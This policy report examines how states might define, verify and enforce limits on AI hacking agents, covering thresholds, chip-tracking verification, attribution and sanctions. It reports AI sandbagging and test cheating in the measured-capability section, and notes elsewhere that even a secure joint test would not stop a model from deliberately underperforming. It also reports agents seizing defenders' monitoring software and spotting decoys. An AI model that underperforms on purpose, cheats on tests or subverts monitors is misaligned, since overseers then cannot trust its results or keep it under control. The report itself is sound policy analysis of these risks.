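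Britain can avoid some of these questions by focusing on the buyer. Since 2022 it has been able to require a licence for items that are not on any control list if they may be intended for the armed forces, police or intelligence services of an embargoed destination, which for this purpose includes China. Bromley and Brockmann report that Britain has used this power against surveillance exports. The power could probably cover a general-purpose model's weights without defining AI. It would not help with a buyer who hid a connection to the Chinese military, or with weights that anyone can download.

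### Measured capability

A capability clause addresses what worries governments, and it would cover a powerful model even if nobody had designed it for hacking. It would also cover the models that Mozilla used to repair Firefox, because a test measures a model's skill and not the user's purpose. It would miss weaker models that could still do serious damage to organisations that patch slowly.

A legal threshold requires a single result for each model, but the same model can get many different scores. In AISI's tests, performance kept rising with the computing budget for each run, so a model could be below the threshold on a small budget and above it on a large one. Better tools and instructions can also raise a score, so a developer cannot promise that a model below the threshold today will stay below it once customers have built new tools around the model.

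Chance can also affect whether a model falls under the sample clause. If a test allows ten attempts, a model that completes the attack 40% of the time over the long run will still succeed at least five times, and so fall under the clause, in about 37% of tests. A model that succeeds 60% of the time will fall outside the clause in about 17% of tests. With 100 attempts, the 40% model would reach half in only about 3% of tests, but running a long attack 100 times costs ten times as much as running it ten times.

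Models can also score below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI Sandbagging* (Van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 could follow instructions to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while performing normally on other tests, and that other models could be trained to hide what they knew unless the user supplied a password. A developer could use either method to avoid a limit. A model might also underperform without instructions if it worked out that a high score would lead to restrictions. Cheating, which Irregular caught GLM-5.3 doing, has the opposite effect and makes a model score above its real ability.

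An agreement could reduce these problems by fixing the model version, tools, budget and number of attempts. The results would then be repeatable, but attackers would not be bound by those conditions. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to publish the test. If they published it, developers could train their models on it. If they kept it secret, a government whose company failed it would have to trust whoever ran it.

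Many governments would need help to apply such a clause. Bromley and Brockmann found that some export authorities, especially in smaller states, lack the technical expertise to assess existing hacking tools, and one was still trying to recruit an expert.

The threshold would go out of date within months, as open-weight models caught up with the leading ones. Negotiators would then have to raise it or try to restrict models that people around the world had already copied. A technical committee could revise the threshold faster than a full conference, but governments would have to accept changes they might have voted against.

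### Training compute

Developers can calculate training compute without testing the finished model. A common estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the developer trains the model. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how the weights should change. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 30 trillion tokens, takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. It falls just under the threshold of 10²⁶ in the sample clause.

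By the same formula, fine-tuning that model on another 10 billion tokens of exploits and attack records would add about 3 × 10²² operations, or 0.03% of the original training total. This could make the model much better at hacking while bringing it barely closer to the threshold. The clause would also miss small models trained only for intrusion, but cover a very large model whose developer had removed hacking material from its training data.

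Developers also learn to train models more efficiently. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only an eighth as many two years later. A fixed compute threshold would probably stay useful longer than a test score, but the models it missed would become more capable over time.

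The Wassenaar list already contains numerical thresholds. The digital rights group Access Now noted that the list's other computer entries are often more precise than its entry on intrusion software. One of them covers software for developing computers whose "adjusted peak performance" exceeds 24 weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. To calculate this, an exporter multiplies each processor's peak speed by 0.9 or 0.3, depending on the processor's design, and adds up the results.

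This formula counts only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long. Developers mostly train AI models with shorter numbers, so a chip could be excellent for AI but score zero because it cannot handle numbers that long. The threshold is precise, but it is based on a kind of performance that matters little for AI.

Compute may work better as a reason to test a model than as a limit. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can contest the presumption. An agreement on intrusion capabilities could similarly use compute to decide which models to test, though this would still miss small, specialised models.

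### The US control on model weights in 2025

The United States briefly adopted a compute threshold. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule concerned exports of AI chips, but a new entry, 4E091, controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to most of the world, with an exception for many companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

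BIS classified weights as technology, as the letter E in 4E091 shows. The Wassenaar text leaves open how to classify weights, and BIS settled this only for its own American entry. The rule exempted published weights, so an open-weight model needed no licence however good it was at hacking. It also controlled only the weights, so it did not stop a foreign customer from using a model over the internet.

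On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries that the rule treated as second-tier.

The withdrawal is weak evidence against compute thresholds, because the complaints were mostly about chips and the ranking of countries. The rule did not last long enough to show whether exporters could apply the threshold or whether it would have kept any model from an attacker. The withdrawal does show that other governments can place little reliance on even a clear threshold if one country can adopt it in January and abandon it in May.

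### Degree of autonomy

An autonomy clause would cover an agent that breaks into a network on its own, whatever the size of its model. It would also cover a hospital's automated security test, unless the drafters exempted tests authorised by the system's owner. But it would not cover an agent that does all the technical work and pauses for a person to press "approve".

Deciding how much independence is too much is also hard. People did only a small part of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, but they may have made the most important decisions. The clause would not cover that campaign if "autonomous" meant that no person took part, but it would cover many ordinary programming agents used for security work if the word meant that a person did not approve every step.

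*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a proposal by Simmons-Edler and colleagues that states should agree on levels of autonomy for weapons. Agreed levels would let drafters set stricter rules for more autonomous systems, and the wording could last for years. But in software, the level of autonomy can be a setting. An operator can require approval for every command during an inspection and turn the requirement off afterwards, so an agent could move in and out of the agreement's scope within seconds.

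### Bargaining over autonomous weapons

Governments can argue for years about such a definition, as the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons show. In 2013, states agreed to discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons. On 21 November, governments agreed to start developing rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft them and that governments left open whether the rules will be binding.

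Governments used definitions to protect weapons they already had or wanted. China, for example, supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. Its 2018 position paper described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all these features, so a ban based on this description would have restricted China very little.

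The US Defense Department uses a broader definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Some air defence systems already in service can do this. The United States could use this definition because its policy requires reviews and human judgement but does not ban the weapons. A ban with the same definition would have required it to give up far more. Governments can therefore accept a broad definition with weak rules or a narrow definition with strict ones, and each can present its position as support for regulation.

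In September, the campaign alliance Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of using similar tactics to try to weaken the agreed text, The Express Tribune reports. Lex International, which funds policy work, listed the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of treaty negotiations, while Brazil, Ireland and Norway led the effort to start them.

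Talks on hacking agents would create the same incentives. A government with advanced agents could propose restricting only those that work with no human involvement, then have an officer launch each operation. A government without such agents could propose a definition that covers its rivals' programs but exempts the commercial tools it buys. The two versions of the Shenzhen understanding already differ in how much human involvement they require.

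Delay would also favour governments that did not want a limit. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI may advance during negotiations. When the autonomous weapons talks began, language models could not carry out an intrusion.

### Use against a forbidden target

A clause based on targets avoids most of these technical disputes because it doesn't require a test score, a compute estimate or an agreed level of autonomy. It would also apply to future models and go out of date more slowly than the others, since hospitals and power grids will still need protection when today's models are obsolete.

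Drafters would have to exempt authorised security tests, or the clause would forbid a government from using AI to test the security of its own hospitals. They would also have to decide how the clause applies in war, when a power grid may supply a military base. The clause would not cover espionage, theft from ordinary companies, or malware that a state had planted but not triggered. It would also not clearly cover an AI agent that reached a hospital by accident, unless it required precautions.

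States could bargain over which targets to list. The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and one of them, commercial facilities, includes casinos and shopping centres. If every state could protect whatever it chose to call critical, the clause might forbid so much that governments would ignore it. A short list of hospitals, emergency response teams and nuclear command systems would be easier to agree on but would leave out many services that people depend on.

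The words "AI systems" would weaken the sample clause. A hospital's investigators may be able to show that someone shut down its computers, but not whether a person or a model chose each command. The attacker could then deny that the clause applied. A ban on disrupting hospitals by any digital means would remove that defence. Drafters would then need to define AI only for additional duties, such as keeping test agents away from the open internet. A broad definition would be easier to accept for those duties because it would not require anyone to give up a model.

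## Could anyone check that a state was keeping a limit?

Governments could probably check a limit on very large AI training runs, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months. They could not reliably check a limit on hacking tools, or on AI agents that a state runs privately on a few dozen chips. Most of the technology proposed for checking AI agreements does not yet exist in a form that rival states could trust.

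### Why cyber tools resist inspection

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors confirm it. The Soviet Union's banned SS-20 and permitted SS-25 looked identical from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz describe. Inspection worked because a missile is a physical object that can't be in two places at once and no longer exists after it is destroyed.

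A hacking tool is a file that a government can copy in seconds. An inspector who watches officials delete one copy cannot tell whether others remain. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, add that a state could recreate what it had deleted. Even an accurate count of tools would be a poor measure of a state's strength, because many tools work only against one particular system.

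Malicious software can be stored on any computer, or on a memory card in a drawer. Borghard and Lonergan argue that inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, because programmers can write such software almost anywhere. They consider it unthinkable that a government would agree, because the inspectors would learn how to break into those networks.

Unlike missiles, many of the most valuable cyber tools can also become useless once a state shows them to anyone. An exploit for a zero-day works only until the software's maker fixes the flaw, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cyber Disarmament* (2026) notes that a vulnerability's value depends on secrecy and timing. If a state showed its exploits to a rival's inspectors, the rival could protect its own systems, warn the maker or use the exploits itself.

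Governments could try to check by spying, as they did with satellites during the Cold War. But a spy agency has to break into a foreign network to see what is there, which is more intrusive than photographing a missile base from space. The victim can't tell whether the intruder is checking compliance, stealing secrets or preparing an attack, and might retaliate. Pleil, a researcher quoted in Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach*, says experts see no chance of verifying controls on cyber weapons, mainly because verification would be so intrusive. Pleil favours banning certain actions instead.

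### The transparency-security trade-off

Inspections can fail even when both states would be better off with an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would gain more by attacking or rearming than by keeping the agreement. If the least monitoring that would deter cheating reveals too much, no agreement is possible.

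In their model, one state might arm in secret, and the other rewards it for not doing so. If the monitoring state relies only on its own intelligence, an agreement can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The symbols have these meanings:

- λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period.
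- τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the benefit of having an agreement, which the monitoring state can use as a reward.
- G is what the cheat would gain from being armed, compared with being caught and punished.
- k is the cost of arming.
- δ discounts gains that come later.

Suppose S is 10, G is 20 and k is 1, and ignore the discount. If arming has a 20% chance of success in each period, monitoring has to catch at least 12.5% of unfinished attempts. If the chance is 40%, monitoring has to catch at least 50%. States that can arm quickly therefore need closer monitoring, and a hacking team can write or buy an exploit much faster than a shipyard can build a battleship. The model also assumes that everyone learns immediately when arming succeeds. This is reasonable for a battleship, but a state can keep a finished exploit secret, so a cyber agreement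 would depend even more on monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several historical negotiations. The great powers limited battleships in the 1920s and 1930s without inspections, because construction took years and spies and newspapers could follow it. They never agreed on limits for air and land forces, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, but it obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow its government.

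Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off between verifying a limit and protecting military secrets. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

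A similar sensor for cyber tools is hard to imagine. A scanner that recognised forbidden exploits would need a description of them, and a state could use that description to build or block them. The scanner would also have to run on every computer where a state might hide an exploit.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) extends the argument to 24 military technologies. It considers how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and businesses use each technology. Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors at a reactor learn little about a country's other forces. Cyber weapons are hard to tell apart from civilian software and depend on technology that governments and businesses use everywhere. The paper calls this combination a "dead zone" and also places drones, motor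 vehicles, modern biotechnology and recent space technology in it. It finds only one arms control agreement for these five technologies, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

The lack of cyber agreements fits this theory but is weak evidence for it. If no major power wants to give up offensive operations, as RUSI believes, there would be no agreement even if inspection were easy.

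Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too, because its military uses will be hidden in code and AI will spread throughout the economy. But training a leading AI model requires thousands of expensive chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with those chips.

### Locating data centres and chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state is using its declared computing power as it claims, and that it has no undeclared computing power. The proposals the paper reviews apply only to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

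Satellites can find large data centres without the other state's permission. A data centre with about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, needs 10 megawatts of power and far more cooling equipment than other buildings of the same size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

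A facility with 1,000 H100 chips has the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 of them fit inside a 12-metre container. Electricity records do not help much at that size, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips. Satellites can therefore find large undeclared data centres today, but they reveal little beyond location and size. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if a state deliberately hid it.

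Inspectors could also track the chips themselves. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. A registry could record each new chip at the factory and follow it until its owner destroyed it. This could detect smuggling and undeclared purchases, but it would also reveal how much computing power each country had. Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and thinks engineers could build such a registry without new research.

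The registry would start with a large gap, because companies have already sold millions of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

A registered chip could also prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Using several servers can narrow down the position. The method could detect that a chip had moved to another region without revealing what it was computing. Ansari considers a software version feasible in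 the near term and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million over several years. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

### Hardware that reports or limits its workload

More ambitious proposals would have chips record what they compute. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but the company designed the counters to help engineers find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying them.

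A "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG, would seal an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case with a second processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations, record the work and stop the chip if its use broke a rule. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its secrets or disable the chip. The device could detect a training run above an agreed size and, in principle, report to inspectors only whether the owner had followed the rule.

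FlexHEGs are still at the research stage. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and another four years to install it in enough data centres. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version. They think engineers could design and test it in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Rival governments would also have to trust the device. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) worry that a manufacturer could build a hidden weakness into it. They suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and that the device could lock itself if the two processors gave different results.

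Inspectors could also take apart randomly chosen devices. If they examined one in every thousand, the chance of finding at least one of n compromised devices would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 63% for 1,000 compromised devices, but only about 3% for 32.

A device that can stop a chip gives whoever controls it power over another country's computers. In one design, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Ansari expects many states to find such a device unacceptable if a rival could use it.

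A simpler method would restrict how fast data can move between groups of chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model answering requests mostly sends short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections but outside links too slow for training. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check the equipment without seeing any code. The speed limit would prevent large training runs, but the chips could still run existing models, including hacking agents.

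### Training records and usage logs

A data centre's operator can record every job that the centre's chips run. Inspectors can then choose some jobs at random, rerun parts of them on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. For a training run, the operator saves the model's weights at intervals, and inspectors repeat some of the steps between two saved versions. Finally, inspectors add up the chip-hours that the recorded jobs don't account for. If the total is too small for a forbidden training run, the operator has complied.

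This procedure, called compute accounting, could detect a large run disguised as permitted work. It could also expose the operator's models, data and code, so Baker and colleagues want inspectors to do the reruns on small computing clusters that both sides help to secure. States have not yet built such clusters, but Ansari considers ordinary inspection visits to data centres possible now.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 paper, proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The recordings would give raw evidence of how the operator used its chips, but only at data centres that inspectors already knew about.

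Besides training, usage logs could reveal intrusions, as they did in the 2025 espionage campaign. But a company's logs contain its customers' private work, and a spy agency's logs would show whom it was targeting. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to check every use of a model because inspectors would have to know about every copy. They suggest keeping the model's weights in a secured, closely monitored data centre, which is impossible once a developer has published the weights.

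### Joint model testing

Two governments might agree that developers must test a model's hacking ability before releasing it. Each would want to know that the other's developers had tested the right model, but neither would want to hand over its weights or test questions. A trusted execution environment, a protected area within a chip, could run the test using only code that both sides had approved and keep each side's material hidden from the other. Inspectors could compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights to confirm that the developer had released the same model.

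Joint testing could catch a developer that skipped the test or swapped the model. But it would also reveal the model's score, which may be a military secret if the model belongs to an army. Large models need several chips at once, and Ansari reported in April 2026 that the protected mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet work across several chips. Even a secure test would not stop a model from deliberately underperforming.

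### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

People can reveal violations too small for satellites or chip records to show. An employee could report a secret training run, or a military unit using a forbidden agent on a single server. Whistleblower programmes and interviews have precedents and need little new technology. Their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Few people may know, because a few operators could run a hundred agents, and a state can punish employees who talk. Interviews may also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. If the evidence comes from an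 intelligence agency, other countries may be unable to check it.

Baker and colleagues believe that any one of the six layers could verify compliance if states developed it fully. But they expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers solve many remaining problems. Ansari similarly finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as secure operation counters and proof of how a developer trained a model, are among the least developed.

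### Training a model compared with running a hundred agents

The amount of hardware that a violation requires largely determines whether these methods can detect it. Suppose a state secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the short-lived American rule of 2025. Some leading models have probably taken more. Assume that:

- An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training achieves 40% of that speed.
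- The state wants to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.
- Each chip uses one kilowatt, including its share of the server.

The number of chips is then

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

Now suppose the state downloads an open-weight model and runs a hundred intrusion agents on it. Assume that:

- The model has 500 billion weights of one byte each, so it takes up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for one copy of the model and the agents' working data.
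- The model uses 40 billion of its weights for each token, since many large open-weight models use only some of their weights at a time. At two operations per weight, a token takes 8 × 10¹⁰ operations.
- Each agent produces 50 tokens per second, and each server runs 25 agents.

The 25 agents on one server need 10¹⁴ operations per second, just over 1% of its top speed. That leaves a wide margin for reading long files and for inefficiency. At 25 agents per server, a hundred agents need four servers, or 32 chips.

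| | Training the model | Running a hundred agents |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 32,000 | 32 |
| Power | 32 megawatts | 32 kilowatts |
| Cost of chips, at $31,000 each | About $1 billion | About $1 million |
| Share of a 50,000-chip data centre | 64% | 0.06% |

A group of a hundred agents needs an estimated 32 chips, and the training run needs a thousand times as many. If the estimate for the agents is ten times too low, the group still needs only 320 chips, far too few for satellites to find. A million unaccounted-for chips would be enough for about 31,000 groups at the original estimate.

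If inspectors could account for 90% of the chip-hours at a declared data centre with 50,000 chips, they could rule out the training run but not the agents, which would fit easily into the unexplained 10%.

Even a very strict treaty might not cover the agents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes banning groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The four servers have only eight chips each and don't need to be connected, so a state could put them in four different buildings. The proposal would work much better for its actual purpose of stopping the development of AI far more capable than people. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and at the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach that total.

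### Which limits could inspectors check?

| Limit | Hardware needed to break it | Could inspectors detect a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| No training runs above 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 chips for 90 days | Probably, with satellites, chip records and access to data centres |
| No fine-tuning of existing models for hacking | 32 chips for about four weeks | Only with an informant or a lucky inspection |
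| No transfer of a model's weights | One portable drive | Only while the weights stay in a few secured data centres |
| No deployment of intrusion agents | 32 chips | Sometimes on commercial services, rarely on private machines |
| No use of agents against hospitals | 32 chips or fewer | Often, but only after the damage, and the victim would still have to identify the attacker |

The fine-tuning estimate uses the earlier example of 3 × 10²² operations and assumes a method that adjusts only a small part of the model, so that the work fits in the chips' memory.

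Inspectors don't need to find the hardware to check a limit on use, since a victim such as a hospital knows when its computers have stopped working. Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting behaviour instead of capabilities for this reason, though they acknowledge that other states could respond only after the harm. Limiting behaviour works less well for espionage, since a victim may never notice that a file was stolen.

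The training limit would also become harder to check over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, then about 14 months from now a state could match the performance of today's 32,000-chip run with fewer than 10,000 chips. Those chips would use less than 10 megawatts, and satellites cannot reliably find sites that small.

States may also learn to spread a training run across many buildings. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents. Those models are small, but if the method worked for much larger ones, a state could divide 32,000 chips among 32 sites, each of which would look like a hospital from above.

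### Is it enough to catch large violations in time?

Supporters of verification reply that inspectors only need to catch violations that would change the balance of power, early enough for other states to react. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement that leaves both sides better off never requires perfect monitoring. Britain knew that spies might miss a slightly overweight battleship, but accepted the naval treaties because a large excess would be obvious. The United States likewise accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations of the INF Treaty.

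Aarne and Petrie make the same argument about AI. They expect some people would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but believe states could govern the most powerful models. Ansari thinks it is enough for tampering with hardware to leave evidence, even if tampering remains possible. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on a similar standard in nuclear inspections.

The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* points out that nuclear arms control also once looked impossible to verify. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control or regulate uranium from the mine onwards, because it saw no other way to prevent cheating. The Soviet Union refused, but by the 1970s both countries could check limits on long-range missiles with satellites.

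This reply is persuasive for large training runs. A state would need time to collect the chips and months to train the model, so inspectors would have several chances to notice. If they found the project halfway through, the model would not be finished. But stopping the project would not remove the hacking ability of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and those models have recently trailed the leading models by only about half a year.

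The reply is much weaker for intrusions, because a violation that uses little hardware can still do great harm. In the accidents Anthropic disclosed, each agent worked for only 10 to 34 hours, so a monthly inspection would probably have come too late. The comparison with satellites is also of limited use. Satellites could show missile silos because the silos were large and stayed in one place, but even a perfect photograph of a container can't show what the chips inside are computing.

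Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting very large deployments. By the same calculation, 100,000 agents would need about 32,000 chips, as many as the training run used. Satellites could find a data centre of that size, but inspectors would need its usage logs to distinguish the agents from an ordinary chatbot service. A state may never need that many agents, since the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign targeted only about 30 organisations.

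## What would happen to a state that broke an agreement?

A state that broke an agreement on cyber operations would probably face public accusations, criminal charges against its officers, and sanctions on some people and companies. Governments already use these penalties, often years after an attack, and there is little evidence that they stop determined states. Losing access to advanced chips would hurt more, but the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has fewer sales left that it could threaten to cut off.

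### How investigators identify an attacker

Investigators usually start by comparing an intruder's malware, servers and methods with those from earlier attacks. They then consider leaked documents, traces of the attackers' language and the political context. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cybersecurity, says a well-supported attribution takes weeks of analysts' work. Attackers can mislead investigators by planting false clues or using another group's tools.

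Intelligence agencies can sometimes watch the attackers directly. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group and into a security camera that showed who entered the group's office.

Even good investigators can disagree about who carried out a cyberattack. In December 2025, hackers attacked Poland's energy grid. British officials said the failed attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity in winter. The security company ESET linked it to a group in Russian military intelligence, while Poland's incident response team linked it to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). In July 2026, it was officially attributed to the FSB's Centre 16, according to Willkie (2026), a law firm's update on sanctions. ESET and the Polish team had both linked the attack to Russia, which may be enough for a diplomatic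 protest, but a sanctions list or an indictment has to name the right people.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a framework that separates three findings about an AI-driven operation: whose system carried it out, who deployed that system, and who commanded the deployment. Proving one does not prove the others. If an agent attacked from a government's server, for example, the government could say that a criminal had hijacked the server or that the agent had exceeded its instructions. The paper cites the Tallinn Manual, an influential expert study of international law in cyberspace, according to which tracing an attack to government systems is usually not enough to hold the state responsible.

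### Knowing and proving

A government may know who attacked it but be unable to show how it knows. If the Dutch had published their camera footage at the time, the Russians would have removed the camera. Governments therefore often announce a conclusion and keep the best evidence secret, which lets the accused state dismiss the accusation. In June 2026 President Vladimir Putin said that European accusations of Russian hacking all rested on the words "highly likely" and that none had been proved, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *歐盟以從事網絡攻擊為由對與俄羅斯有關的9名個人和4家公司實施制裁* (2026).

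The standard of proof depends on what a government wants to do. A public statement usually names a country or an agency and has no fixed standard. An American indictment names individuals, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, and requires probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe they committed a crime. To win a conviction, prosecutors must present much stronger evidence in court.

An agreement could make accusations easier by setting a standard in advance or appointing a panel to examine secret evidence, though states would still have to trust the panel with their sources. A RUSI commentary proposes that Britain make weaker statements, which would identify the people behind an operation without asserting that a state was legally responsible. This would allow faster accusations, but they would be a poor basis for treaty penalties.

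### Do AI agents make attribution harder?

Analysts often recognise hacking groups by their habits. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model could imitate these groups. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the public profiles of five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, and had it attack two simulated networks defended by other AI agents. The model broke into the business network in all ten experiments, but failed to take over the military network in another ten. In the successful attacks, 55 to 80% of the techniques the model used appeared in the profile of the group it was imitating.

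The researchers conclude that individuals can now pass for state hackers, which makes technique a less reliable way to identify an attacker. Their figures support a weaker conclusion because they measure overlap with published lists of techniques. Real groups share many techniques, so some overlap would occur without imitation. The experiments also did not reproduce the other evidence investigators use, such as payments, servers and intelligence sources. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops AI security tools.

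In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents took over the defenders' own monitoring software and used it for command and control, although no group's profile called for this. Shared behavior like this makes different attackers look alike, but it could also help investigators by suggesting that the attackers used the same model.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) uses such habits to identify the model. The researchers built decoy services that offer an intruder something valuable, such as passwords, but first require it to write a short text, for example a record of the change it wants to make. Models differ in their wording and the details they include. The researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, using these texts and any model name the agent gave. In a separate test with four candidates, they identified the program connecting the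 model to its tools in 92% of runs. Agents told to give a false name still left useful clues in their writing.

This method shows which model was used in the attack, but not who used it. The developer's logs may reveal the customer, but not if the model is open-weight. Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an agent recognised 97% of decoys when it had specific clues to look for, compared with 19% without them.

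Rented servers made attacks hard to trace even before AI, as in the Equifax case. Some hosting companies deliberately ignore complaints about their customers. For each server abroad, investigators may also have to ask a foreign government for help, and a hostile government can refuse.

On this evidence, AI agents have made it harder to attribute an attack from its methods alone, but there is no evidence yet that they can stop a well-resourced intelligence agency from identifying the attacker. *Rising From the Ashes* suggests that agents could also help investigators attribute many more incidents by gathering and comparing evidence at a fraction of the present cost.

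### Penalties that governments have used

American prosecutors began charging state-backed hackers in 2014, when they indicted five Chinese army officers. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020) counts 23 further sets of charges by 2020, against people from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria, though some concerned online influence campaigns. Few defendants reach a courtroom, because their governments do not hand them over, but an indictment makes travel risky. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man, after he flew to Milan. American prosecutors accuse him of hacking for Chinese intelligence.

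Governments also expel diplomats. The United States expelled 35 Russians in December 2016 over interference in its presidential election, including the hacking of the Democratic Party. It expelled ten more in April 2021, partly over a large espionage campaign, and Russia expelled ten Americans in return.

Open counter-operations are rare, according to *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions*. During the 2018 American elections, US Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access for a Russian company that ran influence campaigns. In January 2024 the FBI announced that it had cleared hundreds of routers in the United States of malware that Volt Typhoon was using. The FBI's operation was less likely to cause escalation because it affected only equipment in the United States.

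The European Union created a sanctions regime for cyberattacks in 2019. It freezes the assets of listed people and organisations, forbids Europeans to give them money, and bars the people from entering the EU. All 27 members must agree to each listing. In May 2026 the list contained 19 people and seven organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*.

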